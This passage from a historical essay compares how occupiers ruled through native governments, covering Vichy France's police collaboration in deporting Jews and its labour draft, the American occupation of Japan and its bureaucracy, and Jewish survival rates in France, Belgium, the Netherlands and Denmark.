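In April 1942 Laval put René Bousquet, a 32-year-old prefect, in charge of the police. Bousquet wanted to unite France's many separate forces under his own command and free them from German orders. A law of June 1942 moved the gendarmerie from the war ministry to Laval, who in practice left it to Bousquet. The gendarmerie had 37,000 men by 1944. Bousquet offered the Germans a force that would reliably serve their purposes as long as French officers commanded it. According to Seibel, the SS liked the offer because supervising the French police closely would have required considerable resources and caused quarrels.

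On 6 May Heydrich told Bousquet that trains would soon be available to deport stateless Jews from Drancy, a camp outside Paris. A German diplomat reported four months later that Bousquet had asked whether the trains could also take the Jews interned in the unoccupied zone. Bousquet's wording is therefore uncertain, but in June his deputy, Jean Leguay, also suggested taking more Jews from the south and fewer from the north, according to the German official who met Leguay.

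That official was Theodor Dannecker, who represented Adolf Eichmann, the Berlin organiser of the deportations, in Paris. On 11 June Eichmann's office had set France a quota of 100,000 people, but within days Dannecker had to cut it to an initial 39,000 from the occupied zone. On 25 June he told Leguay to plan the arrest of 22,000 Jews in and around Paris and insisted that at least 40 percent be French citizens. He also claimed that Bousquet had already promised 10,000 from the south, which Bousquet denied. The next morning Laval told his ministers that he had never agreed to this and would refuse.

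Within a week the two sides had reached an agreement. Oberg, the SS police commander, offered the French police more autonomy in the occupied zone if they helped with the deportations. Laval, Pétain and Bousquet agreed to help deport foreign and stateless Jews from both zones, and the Germans put off their demand for Jews who were French citizens. On 3 July the French cabinet approved the distinction. Its minutes contrast French Jews with "the rubbish sent here by the Germans themselves". On 8 August Oberg and Bousquet reached a general agreement on how the French and German police would work together.

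The arrests began on 16 July with the Paris round-up. Chemins de mémoire's *Les grandes rafles de juifs en France*, a French government history page, reports that 9,000 French officials carried out the operation using 27,000 cards from a police index of Jews. They arrested fewer than half as many people as there were cards, including children with French citizenship, whom the agreement should have protected. On 30 July a German police post on the demarcation line reported that thousands of Jews were fleeing south, according to *List of Documents*, an inventory of wartime papers on the persecution. In August Vichy's police arrested and handed over more than 10,000 foreign Jews in the south, whom Germany had no means of seizing by itself.

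The deportations from the south caused the first serious public protest. On 23 August priests in the Toulouse archdiocese read out a letter from their archbishop, Jules-Géraud Saliège, who wrote that Jews belonged to the human race and that Christians must not forget it. Other bishops also protested. Vichy had broken with the secular tradition of the French Republic to win over the Church, and it needed to keep the Church's support. Bousquet still demanded harsher measures from his prefects on 30 August. On 2 September Laval asked Oberg to stop pressing for more Jews from the south for the time being, and Laval and Pétain suspended large-scale arrests.

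The Germans gave way and used none of the thirty trains they had ready for October. Oberg and Helmut Knochen, the head of the German security police in France, restrained Eichmann's men because they needed order, French industry and French help against the resistance. Himmler supported them. Vichy had found that it could refuse, at least for a while. But French police did not stop arresting Jews altogether. There were mass arrests in Marseille in January 1943, and a year later the Paris police reported another 643 foreign Jews in custody.

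Seibel attributes Laval's change of mind mainly to the bishops, who made the deportations politically damaging for him. EHRI also cites pressure from the United States. Seibel says he and the historian Insa Meinen sometimes disagreed about how much the Church mattered compared with military and geopolitical factors, and that he ended up giving the Church more weight than he had first wanted to. The dates support his view, since Laval made his request ten days after Saliège's letter and the Allies did not land in North Africa until November. But the protest worked because it reached a government that depended on Catholic support and that Germany did not want to lose.

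### Workers for prisoners

By the spring of 1942 Germany was short of labour, because the war in the Soviet Union had not ended quickly. Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler had put in charge of finding foreign workers, wanted 150,000 skilled men from France. To avoid conscription, Laval proposed an exchange, the *relève*, in which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three workers who went there. Hitler agreed to free 50,000 prisoners on those terms. Laval announced the scheme on the radio on 22 June and hinted at terrible consequences if workers did not volunteer.

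Too few workers volunteered to go to Germany. In September 1942 Vichy made men aged 18 to 50 and many unmarried women liable for compulsory work. In February 1943 it created the *Service du travail obligatoire*, which required two years of labour service from every man born between 1920 and 1922. The number of French civilians working in Germany rose from about 135,000 in November 1942 to 649,000 in the autumn of 1943, while the number of French prisoners there fell from 931,000 to 739,000. Even if all 192,000 of those prisoners had gone home, which is unlikely, France would have sent almost three workers, most of them conscripts, for each prisoner returned. Together, the workers and prisoners in Germany made up about a tenth of the French labour force.

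The labour draft did more damage to Vichy than the other two bargains. The payments hurt nearly everyone, but people experienced them as shortages and high prices, which they could blame on the war. The police agreement had sacrificed foreigners. The draft sent French policemen to collect the sons of ordinary families, and those who did not want to go had to hide. EHRI reports that resistance groups and escape networks grew sharply from the autumn of 1942, and some Jews used these networks too. Laub (2003), in *German military administration in France, 1940-1944*, observes that until 1943 refugees from eastern Europe and veterans of the Spanish Civil War had carried out most of the resistance activity. The draft then gave many Frenchmen a personal reason to join them.

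The draft also divided the Germans. Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, saw that French factories could not produce more for Germany while Sauckel was taking away their workers, so he exempted the staff of selected plants. Vichy had used its authority to conscript men whom part of the German government would have preferred to keep working in French factories.

### Did Vichy shield the French?

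At Pétain's trial in 1945, his lawyers argued that he had acted as a shield, sparing the French the fate of Poland by staying in office and giving way on some points. Robert Aron made a similar case in his 1954 history of the regime. Robert Paxton rejected it in *Vichy France* (1972), which he based largely on German records. He found that Vichy had repeatedly sought a partnership that Hitler did not want, and had used the occupation to carry out its own political programme. One of his examples is Darlan's unanswered note of July 1941, which he called "the most ambitious French proposal of the Vichy period".

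The economic evidence gives little support to the argument that Vichy shielded the French. Official rations fell to 1,500 calories a day for an adult, lower than in Hungary, Bulgaria or Romania. Poland is a poor comparison because Germany never planned to treat the French as it treated the Poles. A fairer comparison would be with a France that had no government of its own and was run by civil servants under German supervision, but how much the French would have consumed then is guesswork.

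The strongest evidence in Vichy's defence is the fate of the Jews in France. About three quarters of the 320,000 survived. Some 24,500 of the roughly 80,000 who died were French citizens. If there were about as many citizens as foreigners, as EHRI indicates, roughly 15 percent of the citizens died and 35 percent of the foreigners. Vichy's refusals account for part of that difference. In August 1943, after months of negotiation, Pétain also refused to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship, which would have exposed them to deportation.

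But at least 61 percent of the dead had either reached German custody through the regular French police or died in French-run camps. EHRI concludes that Germany deported significantly more people with Vichy's help than it could have alone. The success of the September refusal also weakens the defence. If the government could stop large-scale arrests in September by asking, it might have obtained better terms in July, when German police in France were just as few. Laval cannot have been sure of that beforehand, but there is no sign that he tried to protect the foreign Jews in the south, whom Germany could not reach without him. Paxton's argument is stronger. Vichy did protect some people, but it chose them according to its own prejudices and gave up the others to improve its bargaining position.

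### Nationalists on both sides

Vichy was a government of fervent nationalists that served a foreign conqueror. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that this is odd only if nationalism normally produces resistance. In France, collaborators and resisters were both nationalists, so nationalism cannot explain why people chose one side over the other. Kocher and colleagues explain the choice by the course of the war and French party politics. Right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win and saw collaboration as a chance to suppress the French left, and their persecution of the left then helped to create the resistance.

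Events in 1941 fit this account well. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Pétain and Darlan publicly joined in German anti-communist propaganda, even while the German army was shooting French hostages. In August the Paris police took part in a German-organised raid on "Jews and communists".

Collaborating nationalists could also be hostile to Germany. Reviews in History, discussing a book by Simon Kitson, reports that French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, and that several dozen were executed. This was consistent with Vichy's wider policy of helping Germany while resisting German intrusions on its own sovereignty. For the same reason, Bousquet was willing to have his men arrest Jews but objected when a German captain gave them orders.

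According to Seibel, the Germans considered patriots more dependable partners than French admirers of Nazism, who were often incompetent. A patriotic police chief would make arrests himself to deny the Germans an excuse to interfere, so they didn't have to order each one. But his cooperation depended on what he thought was good for France, and he had much less reason to help if he stopped expecting a German victory.

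The French case shows that an occupier can obtain a great deal from people who do not share its aims, if they believe that cooperation will help them against opponents at home. It cannot show how much fear of the left and the expectation of a German victory each mattered, because in 1940 the same people tended to have both.

### After November 1942

On 8 November 1942 Allied troops landed in French North Africa. Three days later German forces crossed the demarcation line and occupied the south. The French navy sank its ships at Toulon to keep the Germans from seizing them, and Germany disbanded the small army the armistice had allowed. Most of the French empire had passed to the Allies or soon would. Vichy no longer had an unoccupied zone, and it had lost nearly everything it could have threatened to bring to the Allied side. In December Germany raised France's daily payment by two thirds.

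Vichy still had its administration and its legal authority. Germany wanted a law denaturalising Jews because it would have made the next deportations a French measure, and Pétain's refusal in August 1943 left German plans for large-scale deportations unfulfilled. The Germans then stopped seeking French agreement. Eichmann's envoy Alois Brunner and a team of SS officers hunted both French and foreign Jews with the help of small French fascist groups. They never managed arrests on the scale of 1942 because they had too few men and the escape networks were by then large. Jews in the south were also harder to find because they had never had to wear the yellow star.

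The Germans also trusted the regular French police less and less, since nobody knew what they would do if the Allies landed in France. In the autumn of 1943 the SS armed the Milice, a paramilitary force that had grown out of a veterans' movement loyal to Pétain. Its members were ready to fight the resistance, though German officers thought them undisciplined. In December Oberg forced Bousquet out and had the Milice's leader, Joseph Darnand, put in charge of the police. Bousquet's agreement with Oberg had kept the French police under a chief of Vichy's choosing for sixteen months.

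## Japan under American occupation

Like France in 1940, Japan still had a government when it surrendered in August 1945, but that government had much less to bargain with than Vichy. It had no unoccupied zone, no fleet or empire to offer another power, and no hope that the occupier might yet lose the war. It did have a working administration, which the Americans needed. The occupation, which lasted until April 1952, was Allied in name, but the United States ran it through General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP). The abbreviation also came to mean his headquarters in Tokyo.

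### The instruction of September 1945

Japan's first offer to surrender, on 10 August, asked the Allies to leave the emperor's powers as sovereign untouched. The United States replied that the emperor and the government would be subject to the supreme commander (Finn 1992, *Winners in Peace*). This reply implied that MacArthur would have an emperor and a government to give orders to, though the United States did not promise to keep either. On 15 August Emperor Hirohito told his subjects by radio that Japan had accepted the Allied terms, and his armies stopped fighting.

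MacArthur soon expected the Japanese to dispute what they had agreed to, starting with an order to hand over archives and diplomatic property. Acheson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman*, recommended settling the extent of MacArthur's authority at once. Truman approved the U.S. State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur (Message No. 1)* (1945) on 6 September. The instructions made the emperor and the government subordinate to MacArthur and told him not to let the Japanese question his powers. He was to control Japan through its own government "to the extent that such an arrangement produces satisfactory results", but he could act directly or use force whenever he thought it necessary. The United States would carry out the intentions it had announced at Potsdam in July as its own policy, without accepting that it had a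 contract with Japan.

Unlike French officials in 1941, who could cite a clause of the armistice when they refused a German demand, Japanese officials had no such clause, and MacArthur could lawfully push them aside at any time. How seriously they took that threat depended on whether the United States could govern Japan without them.

### Would direct rule have taken millions?

MacArthur argued publicly that the Americans could not practicably govern Japan without its existing government. His *Statement Issued by the Supreme Commander, Allied Forces in Japan* of 17 September (MacArthur, 1945) stated that a military government might have required "several million troops". The Americans would have had to replace hundreds of thousands of professional and junior staff, which would have taken many years. Because he was using the existing government, he expected to need no more than 200,000 men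 within six months.

His superiors were furious. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation, by the Acting Secretary of State* (1945), Truman thought the statement incorrect and very damaging. The War Department did not believe it could count on so small a garrison and feared that the forecast would undermine support for the draft. The State Department worried that Asians would conclude that America was leaving the Far East and trusting to Japanese good faith. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Occupation of Japan* (1945) reported that Acheson then rebuked MacArthur at a press conference. Acheson said he was surprised that anybody could say what forces the occupation would need, and he reminded reporters that Washington made the policy and the army carried it out. In a telegram to General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, MacArthur defended the number as a "personal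 estimate" given under heavy pressure from the press.

Washington objected to the small garrison and to MacArthur's announcing it. Nobody in these exchanges denied that direct rule would need more people, and Washington had ordered indirect rule eleven days earlier.

Estimates of the number of American troops in Japan at the end of 1945 range from about 350,000 to 430,000. A British Commonwealth force of up to 40,000 joined them in 1946, while demobilisation cut the American force roughly in half. American spending on the troops' upkeep fell from $330 million in the fiscal year 1946 to $142.5 million in 1948. The garrison therefore shrank to roughly the size MacArthur had forecast. At 200,000, there was about one soldier for every 375 Japanese, a ratio between the two estimates for occupied France in 1942. Some of these troops had little to do with governing Japan. In December 1945 American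 planners expected that the United States would have to send many more men of its own if the Soviet Union and China sent contingents, but neither country did.

The small garrison is evidence that indirect rule needed few troops, but not that direct rule would have taken millions, since nobody tried it. MacArthur was also arguing for a policy he favoured, so his estimate needs an independent check, which the size of the Japanese state provides. The communications service alone employed 400,000 people, according to a Japanese letter of March 1946 cited in *Nothing New?* (Wollnik 2026), a study of the ministry that ran it. If the Americans had needed to replace every postman and telephone operator, MacArthur's number would have been reasonable. But a military government could have kept these workers and put Americans in charge of the ministries and prefectures, which would have taken thousands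 of people, or perhaps tens of thousands.

The United States would have struggled to find even thousands of administrators for Japan. *A Study of Postwar Japan (1945-1950)*, a US Army thesis (Brinson, 2006), reports that the United States had trained just over 2,000 officers for military government and civil affairs in Japan by August 1945. Few Americans could read a Japanese tax register. The shortage was real, but it was mainly of administrators who knew the language, and MacArthur made it sound much larger by stating it as a number of soldiers.

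### The case for keeping Hirohito

He used a similar argument to protect the emperor. On 29 November 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent MacArthur a secret message, which the blogger dancept1 (2021) transcribed in *General MacArthur's report, concerning exemption of the Emperor from War Criminals*. The chiefs told him that Hirohito was not immune from trial as a war criminal and ordered him to collect evidence discreetly. They expected the question of a trial to come up "when it appears that the occupation can proceed satisfactorily without him".

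MacArthur replied to Eisenhower on 25 January 1946 that the occupation badly needed the emperor. According to the National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower, Commander in Chief, U.S. Army Forces, Pacific* (2003), he had found no evidence of war crimes by the emperor, and he warned that a trial would cause so much disorder that the United States would need a longer occupation with more soldiers and civilian staff. In the telegram, he called the emperor's part in affairs of state "largely ministerial" and said he might need a million men, five times the garrison he had forecast in September.

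In the National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito*, the historian Richard Frank calls the telegram a whitewash based on an investigation that never happened. By Frank's account, MacArthur had decided before the surrender to use the emperor as a "wedge". The Americans would tell the Japanese that the militarists had betrayed their emperor, who would now lead them to peace and support the occupation's reforms. Having already made this plan, MacArthur was unlikely to find evidence against the emperor.

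Hirohito was still of real use to the occupation, even if MacArthur overstated it. His order in August 1945 helped end the fighting without an invasion. By January 1946 the army in Japan had given up its weapons, so a revolt would have been far less dangerous, but the country faced a famine that could have killed millions. Frank accepts that the emperor helped keep order during the food crisis, though American grain prevented the famine. He thinks the United States should have kept Hirohito through that first year and then made him abdicate. That would have tested MacArthur's prediction at a safer time. Instead, Acheson (1946) told American diplomats in an April circular telegram that the orders for war crimes trials barred action against the emperor without a special directive. No such directive ever came, and Hirohito reigned until his death in 1989.

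### How a directive reached a school

On 22 October 1945 SCAP ordered the Japanese government to change how it ran the country's schools. The order went first to the Central Liaison Office, a Japanese agency that handled all official business with the occupation. The liaison office passed it to the education ministry, which had to turn it into Japanese regulations and send them to the governors of the 46 prefectures. The governors, whom the home minister still appointed, instructed the schools, so headmasters received the new rules from the same offices that had sent them the wartime ones.

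The Americans had a separate chain of command to find out what the headmaster then did. *Administration of Military Government in Japan at the Prefectural Level* (Braibanti 1949) describes it. The chain ran from SCAP to the Eighth Army in Yokohama, then through two corps and regional headquarters to a military government team in each prefectural capital. In February 1946, almost four months after the original order, the Eighth Army directed its teams to inspect schools. An education officer who found a forbidden textbook in use would normally report it up the American chain so that SCAP could complain to the ministry in Tokyo. The ministry could then write to the governor again.

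The two chains met at the prefecture. The Americans had no administrative offices below that level, and the Japanese alone ran the counties, towns and villages. Braibanti counted nearly 2,000 military government staff in the prefectures, or about one for every 40,000 Japanese. Germany had proportionally more officials in France in the summer of 1944, with one for every 34,000 inhabitants. The comparison somewhat understates the American presence, because it omits the large headquarters in Tokyo and the counter-intelligence units, whose mainly Japanese-American staff had even closer contact with the population than the teams did.

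Washington's policy was to use the Japanese government without supporting it, but Braibanti found that officers in the field could not easily do one without the other. Many of them had never held a position of authority in government and were in awe of the prefectural officials they supervised. One group saluted the emperor when he visited their prefecture. Without meaning to, such officers tended to side with local officials against Japanese liberals, and sometimes against reforms from their own headquarters.

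Others saw American control as very tight. Roehner (2009), in *Relations Between Allied Forces and the Population of Japan*, quotes the Tokyo bureau chief of the *New York Times*, who wrote in 1948 that parliament was a rubber stamp for the cabinet and the cabinet a rubber stamp for the occupation. Roehner, a physicist, adds that as late as 1951 the transport ministry needed SCAP's permission to scrap a merchant ship. These examples show that the Americans could veto almost anything, but only if it reached them, and Japanese officials drafted, translated and carried out most of the papers. Finn describes Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister for about two thirds of the occupation, as a filter through which important orders passed.

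### The purge and the civil service

SCAP could also remove people. On 4 January 1946 it ordered the Japanese government to expel militarists and ultranationalists from influential positions. TIME's *Japan* (1946) reported that Prime Minister Shidehara accepted the resignations of five ministers and replaced them with veteran conservatives and bureaucrats rather than liberals or social democrats, and that the press complained.

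The Japanese government ran the purge itself, and SCAP checked a sample of the results. In the first half of 1947, according to SCAP's *Two Years of Occupation* (1947), the Americans reviewed 16,047 decisions about people in important posts and disagreed with 47. The purge's effect varied greatly between groups. The figures for civil servants come from a study by Hans Baerwald, which Koh cites in *Japan's Administrative Elite*.

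| Group | Screened | Removed or barred | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career officers, military police and intelligence agents, 1946 | None individually | 183,000 | All | SCAP |
| Candidates for the lower house, 1946 | 3,384 | 252 | 7.4% | SCAP |
| Civil servants, 1946 to 1948 | 42,251 | 830 | Just under 2% | Koh |
| Everyone screened, January to July 1947 | 563,099 | 1,681 | 0.3% | SCAP |

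Only 145 of the civil servants removed were senior. The total number screened may be unreliable, since SCAP's report gives a nearly identical number, 42,252, for members of local election committees. That could be a coincidence, but if it is not, the percentage does not describe the career bureaucracy, and the count of 145 is the more reliable figure.

These figures understate the purge's effect, because people left before a committee could examine them. About 20,000 resigned to avoid being listed. In the 1946 election, 268 politicians whom the wartime government had recommended to voters in 1942 did not stand again. Other orders removed some 6,000 members of the political police and 5,000 teachers. Hundreds of former officials of the Home Ministry, which had directed the police, also lost their posts. Dower notes in *The Useful War* that these removals were temporary, and he calls the purge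 of the bureaucracy as a whole negligible.

The Americans did not need the Japanese army, which they meant to abolish, and voters could choose new politicians. But the Americans had no quick way to replace experienced officials, whom they were relying on to run the purge. In Iraq in 2003, the American authorities dismissed the army and also removed senior members of the ruling party from the civil service.

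### What the officials did with American reforms

SCAP knew that the bureaucracy it had left in office might oppose it. In January 1946 Milton Esman, a young lieutenant who had worked for the US Civil Service Commission, warned his superiors that of Japan's old centres of power "only the bureaucracy remains unimpaired". He predicted that it would outlast the occupation and shape Japan afterwards, and he wanted headquarters to press it relentlessly to change.

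The bureaucrats had already started on a reform of their own. In September 1945, Koh writes, the cabinet told its legislation bureau to draft a plan to forestall an American one. Shidehara's cabinet approved the result in November. It simplified official titles and replaced the three old ranks of civil servant with grades called 1, 2 and 3. Most of the other items promised only further study. The plan left out a central personnel agency, which Japanese reformers had been proposing since 1936 and which the ministries had resisted because it would have weakened their control over their own staff. Koh calls the changes more cosmetic than substantive. SCAP's Government Section, the department in charge of political reform, recognised this too but cleared the plan in February 1946 as a step in the right direction. At the time, the section was trying to lead the Japanese towards reform without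 issuing orders.

Rivalry between ministries gave the Americans an opening to reform the civil service. In May 1946 the finance minister asked SCAP to invite American experts to help revise civil-service pay. He had not told the legislation bureau, which was responsible for the civil service as a whole, and he had to apologise to its director before the cabinet would endorse the request. The Americans treated the request as an invitation to redesign the entire system and sent a mission under Blaine Hoover, a civil-service specialist, who had a new law drafted without Japanese input. The draft provided for a powerful personnel agency and banned strikes by civil servants. In June 1947 Hoover gave it to the new Socialist prime minister, Katayama Tetsu, and reportedly demanded that parliament pass it unchanged within weeks. Japanese officials compared themselves to a man who pokes a bush and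 drives out a snake, dismayed at what the request had led to.

Hoover then went home on extended leave, and the officials used his absence to write their own version. It removed the main clauses banning strikes and took away much of the new agency's independence, including control over its own finances, though Katayama's covering letter of 31 July described the changes as minor. The Government Section accepted these changes in August. The two sides still disagreed about one concept in job grading, so the Japanese left it in the English text and deleted it from the Japanese text, the version parliament would vote on.

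When Hoover discovered the deletion, the Americans had the legislation bureau temporarily abolished. In 1948 they also had the law amended to ban strikes and strengthen the personnel agency. The officials had delayed these changes by about a year, which showed how much an occupier depends on its intermediaries when it cannot easily read its own laws.

Communications officials were more patient. The wartime government had abolished their ministry in 1943, and by 1945 all that remained of it was a board under the cabinet. Wollnik traces their campaign to regain ministerial rank. The cabinet did not consult the Americans before deciding, on 21 December 1945, to restore the ministry. Alfred Hussey of the Government Section learned of the decision from a newspaper, and in January SCAP forbade any reorganisation without its permission.

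In March the liaison office tried again, with arguments better suited to its American readers. It blamed the militarists for abolishing the ministry, said the new democratic era needed good telephones, and added that the employees urgently wanted a minister. Wollnik found no such demand from their union. Officials also warned of a strike, but SCAP's labour experts investigated and considered one unlikely.

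The Americans disagreed about the request. Hussey wanted to keep communications out of politics, perhaps under a public corporation. Two of his colleagues suspected entrenched bureaucrats of trying to strengthen their position. Esman also distrusted the bureaucracy, but he supported the request because he saw no convincing argument against it. On 13 June 1946 General Courtney Whitney, the head of the section, consulted MacArthur and approved it. Whitney reasoned that because the occupation worked through the Japanese government, the Japanese had to respect that government, and needless interference would damage its dignity. The same reasoning would have supported almost any request that did not directly threaten the occupation. MacArthur needed officials to have authority of their own, which they could also use for their own aims.

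### Did the bureaucracy survive intact?

Most historians have concluded that Japan's bureaucracy kept its power under the American occupation. T. J. Pempel judged that the occupation hardly affected the bureaucracy's overall structure and character. Chalmers Johnson argued that bureaucrats effectively governed Japan from 1948 to 1955. John Dower argued that their power grew under the Americans, and he points out that men who had made their names during the war filled the most powerful positions after it. Historians usually explain this largely by indirect rule. The Americans weakened the army, the big business groups and the old politicians but continued to work through the ministries.

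Daniel Wollnik challenges this view in an article published in the *Asia-Pacific Journal* on 8 January 2026. He argues that historians have studied individual careers or the power of the bureaucracy as a whole, and have neglected what happened to particular ministries. The communications officials who got their ministry back in 1946 soon lost it again. In July 1948 MacArthur told the prime minister to separate the post from telecommunications, though a joint committee of Americans and ministry officials had proposed keeping them together. The ministry was split in two in 1949, and in 1952 telecommunications went to a public corporation, now NTT. Tanaka Kakuei, a postal minister in the 1950s and later prime minister, complained that a first-class ministry had become a third-class one.

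The Home Ministry is a more important example. It had appointed the governors, controlled the police, supervised elections and settled disputes between other ministries. The Japanese government abolished it in 1947 under strong American pressure. Officials in competing ministries supported the abolition because they hoped to take over its influence in the prefectures. Johnson had seen the same thing in the struggles over industrial policy, where he thought the American authorities were "sometimes the queen but more often merely a pawn".

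Wollnik is right that "unchanged" is too strong, since voters now elected the governors, whom a ministry had previously appointed. But his main case is a single ministry, and it partly supports the older view. According to the purge studies he cites, only 13 of its officials were examined in 1946 and early 1947, and none were removed. After the ministry was split, almost all its technical staff moved to the new telecommunications ministry and then to NTT. The two sides disagree largely because one looks at institutions and the other at personnel. The Americans could abolish a ministry when they pressed hard, especially if its rivals wanted its powers, but they rarely got rid of the people who had worked there. Many of the Home Ministry's officials moved to its successors, such as the ministries of welfare and labour.

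## Comparisons between occupied countries

The histories of Vichy France and occupied Japan show what occupiers and officials gained from each other, but not what would have happened if the occupier had governed differently. Comparing neighbouring countries can give a rough answer. If Germany ruled two similar countries in the same years, one through a native government and the other without one, that may explain any difference in how their people fared.

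Comparing occupied countries is difficult because there were few of them and they differed in many ways at once. Compared with France and Belgium, the Netherlands had more German police for its population, an administration full of SS and Nazi Party men, little forest to hide in and identity cards that were hard to forge. It also lost the largest share of its Jews of the three. Three countries are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. Moreover, Germany gave the Netherlands a Nazi commissioner because it had more ambitious plans for the Dutch, so the worse outcome there might reflect those plans as much as the method of rule. Comparisons are more convincing where historians can follow the steps from cause to result, or check an explanation against differences inside one country.

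### Jewish deaths in France, Belgium and the Netherlands

About 25 percent of the Jews in France died in the persecution, 40 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in the Netherlands. Few people could have predicted that order in 1940. None of the three countries had anti-Jewish laws, and the Jews of the Netherlands were especially well established. About 85 percent of them came from families that had been integrated citizens for generations, while more than 90 percent of the Jews in Belgium were immigrants or refugees.

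Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, the historians who wrote the EHRI comparison, counted how many victims each country's regular police had helped to seize. Dividing their counts by the whole Jewish population gives these approximate rates:

| Country | Jewish population | Seized with the help of native regular police | Seized in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 320,000 | 15% | 10% | 25% |
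| Belgium | 66,000 | 7% | 32% | just under 40% |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 19% | 58% | 76% |

The French figures are for deaths, including those in French-run camps, while the Belgian and Dutch figures are for deportees, a small number of whom came back.

Unlike Dutch and Belgian police, French police were involved in most of the Jewish deaths in their country. Relative to the whole Jewish population, though, the French and Dutch police did similar damage. Most of the difference between the countries is in the next column, which covers the German police, local Nazis, paid informers and written orders to report. Griffioen and Zeller attribute only about a third of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium to the Dutch police. Regular police seized 12 percentage points more of the Jewish population in the Netherlands, out of a total gap of about 35 points.

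The rest of their explanation starts with who could stop the German police. In the Netherlands, the SS police chief, Rauter, commanded both the German and the Dutch forces, and no Dutch authority had the power to refuse him. In Belgium, the chief military administrator, Reeder, kept most of the German police under his own command and wanted to avoid unrest. In July 1942 he and Himmler agreed to leave the country's Jewish citizens, about 4,000 people, alone for the time being. The exemption lasted until September 1943, and by then many had gone into hiding. In France, Vichy's refusals in September 1942 and August 1943 each upset German plans for mass deportations.

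The German police in the Netherlands could plan methodically because nobody interfered. In the summer of 1942 they sent Jews written orders to report for work in the East. About half ignored the orders, as about half did in Belgium. The police then took hostages in Amsterdam and threatened to send them, and anyone caught in hiding, to Mauthausen, which Dutch Jews already knew meant death. Since the start of the year Jewish men had been going to labour camps in the north and east. In October the police emptied the camps and arrested the men's families as well, more than 12,000 people in all.

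The Germans also worked through the Jewish Council of Amsterdam, which they had set up in 1941 to pass on their orders. From September 1942 the council helped hand out temporary exemptions from deportation, which covered up to 46,000 people that December. An exemption gave a family a reason to stay at their registered address, where the police could find them once the exemption was withdrawn. The council had almost no bargaining power because it had no formal status and took its orders directly from German officials in the city. The equivalent organisation in France answered formally to a French government agency.

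In Belgium, German military police raided the Jewish districts of Antwerp and Brussels in public view in August and September 1942. This alerted the remaining Jews, who took off their yellow stars, looked for false papers and hid, and by the end of October deportations had dropped permanently. In Belgium, as in France, the labour draft that autumn also led to networks that helped people hide. Griffioen and Zeller find that similar networks appeared in the Netherlands only after the strikes of April and May 1943, about eight months later.

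### A test within the Netherlands

Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, objects that historians have tried to explain the national survival rate even though survival varied greatly from place to place. He and Peter Tammes matched the names of 126,619 Jews on wartime lists from 306 Dutch municipalities against a memorial book of the dead. They found that 20 percent survived in the province of Drenthe, compared with 51 percent in Utrecht. Survival also varied within Belgium, from 35 percent in Antwerp, where the city police had helped with the arrests, to 63 percent in Brussels.

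Germany had replaced many Dutch mayors with sympathisers. Croes and Tammes tested whether Jews fared worse under these mayors, using the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish inhabitants, and found no significant difference. With so few municipalities, they could have missed a modest effect. But the result fits Griffioen and Zeller's account of control, since a mayor's loyalties may no longer have mattered much when the police answered to Rauter.

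Croes also doubts that Dutch Jews hid too late. He estimates that at least 28,000 went into hiding, many of them as soon as the deportations began, and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000. In Belgium, where about as many hid, he estimates that at most 8,240 were caught. In Amsterdam, a squad of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties made more than 8,000 arrests of Jews, whether in hiding or not. In Utrecht, the German security police left most of the hunt to a group of Dutch detectives and supervised them loosely. The detectives let many Jews go, sometimes for money. Croes thinks this lax hunt, which also began late, contributed to the province's high survival rate. If he is right, delegating the hunt to these detectives helped Jews survive.

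He goes too far when he argues that, because officials registered Jews in the same way throughout the Netherlands, registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate. Uniform registration cannot explain why a larger share of Jews survived in Utrecht than in Drenthe, but it could still have lowered survival in both. Testing that would mean comparing countries again, because it requires one with a worse register.

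### Denmark in October 1943

Nearly all of Denmark's roughly 8,000 Jews survived. Danish ministers made clear early in the occupation that they would not accept anti-Jewish laws. The historian Michael Mogensen, in the book edited by Jensen and Jensen, writes that German diplomats in Copenhagen avoided raising the subject with the government because they feared it would resign. A resignation would have put food deliveries to Germany and the diplomats' own influence at risk.

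That protection ended when the cabinet stopped governing on 29 August 1943. Werner Best now expected deportations sooner or later. He recommended carrying them out while the German army still held emergency powers, so that the army would take the blame. Then he told his maritime attaché, Georg Duckwitz, when the raid would happen, and on 28 September Duckwitz warned his Danish contacts. According to Mogensen, Best leaked the date because he still had to work with the Danish civil servants running the ministries, and a successful deportation of thousands of people would have made that very hard.

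On the night of 1 October, about 1,800 German policemen, guided by Danish Nazis, went to the homes of Denmark's Jews and caught 284 people. Over the following weeks, more than 7,000 people crossed to Sweden in 600 to 700 boat trips. The German navy intercepted none of the boats at sea. Germany eventually deported 474 people, of whom 53 died.

A Danish coast guard of more than 1,000 men was responsible for stopping the boats. Denmark had set it up under its policy of cooperation to prevent people from leaving illegally. Many of its officers ignored the crossings, and others helped to organise them. The Germans had known for weeks that they could not rely on the coast guard, but they did not replace it. When the Gestapo caught people helping Jews to escape, it handed them over to Danish courts, where the maximum sentence was three months. Helping was still dangerous, and one student died in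 a gunfight at a harbour. Fishermen charged for this risk, and sometimes charged far more than it justified. At the peak, a place on a boat cost about 2,000 kroner, when an industrial worker earned around 2 kroner an hour. Aid groups raised money for those who could not pay.

Mogensen doubts that the rescue would have worked before 1943. By that year Germany was losing the war, Danes had just been on strike against the occupation, and Sweden was willing to take everyone. The Danish government's cooperation had kept Germany from acting during the worst year of the deportations elsewhere. When that cooperation collapsed, thousands of officials, including the coast guard, had little reason to keep obeying.

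### Did native governments protect people?

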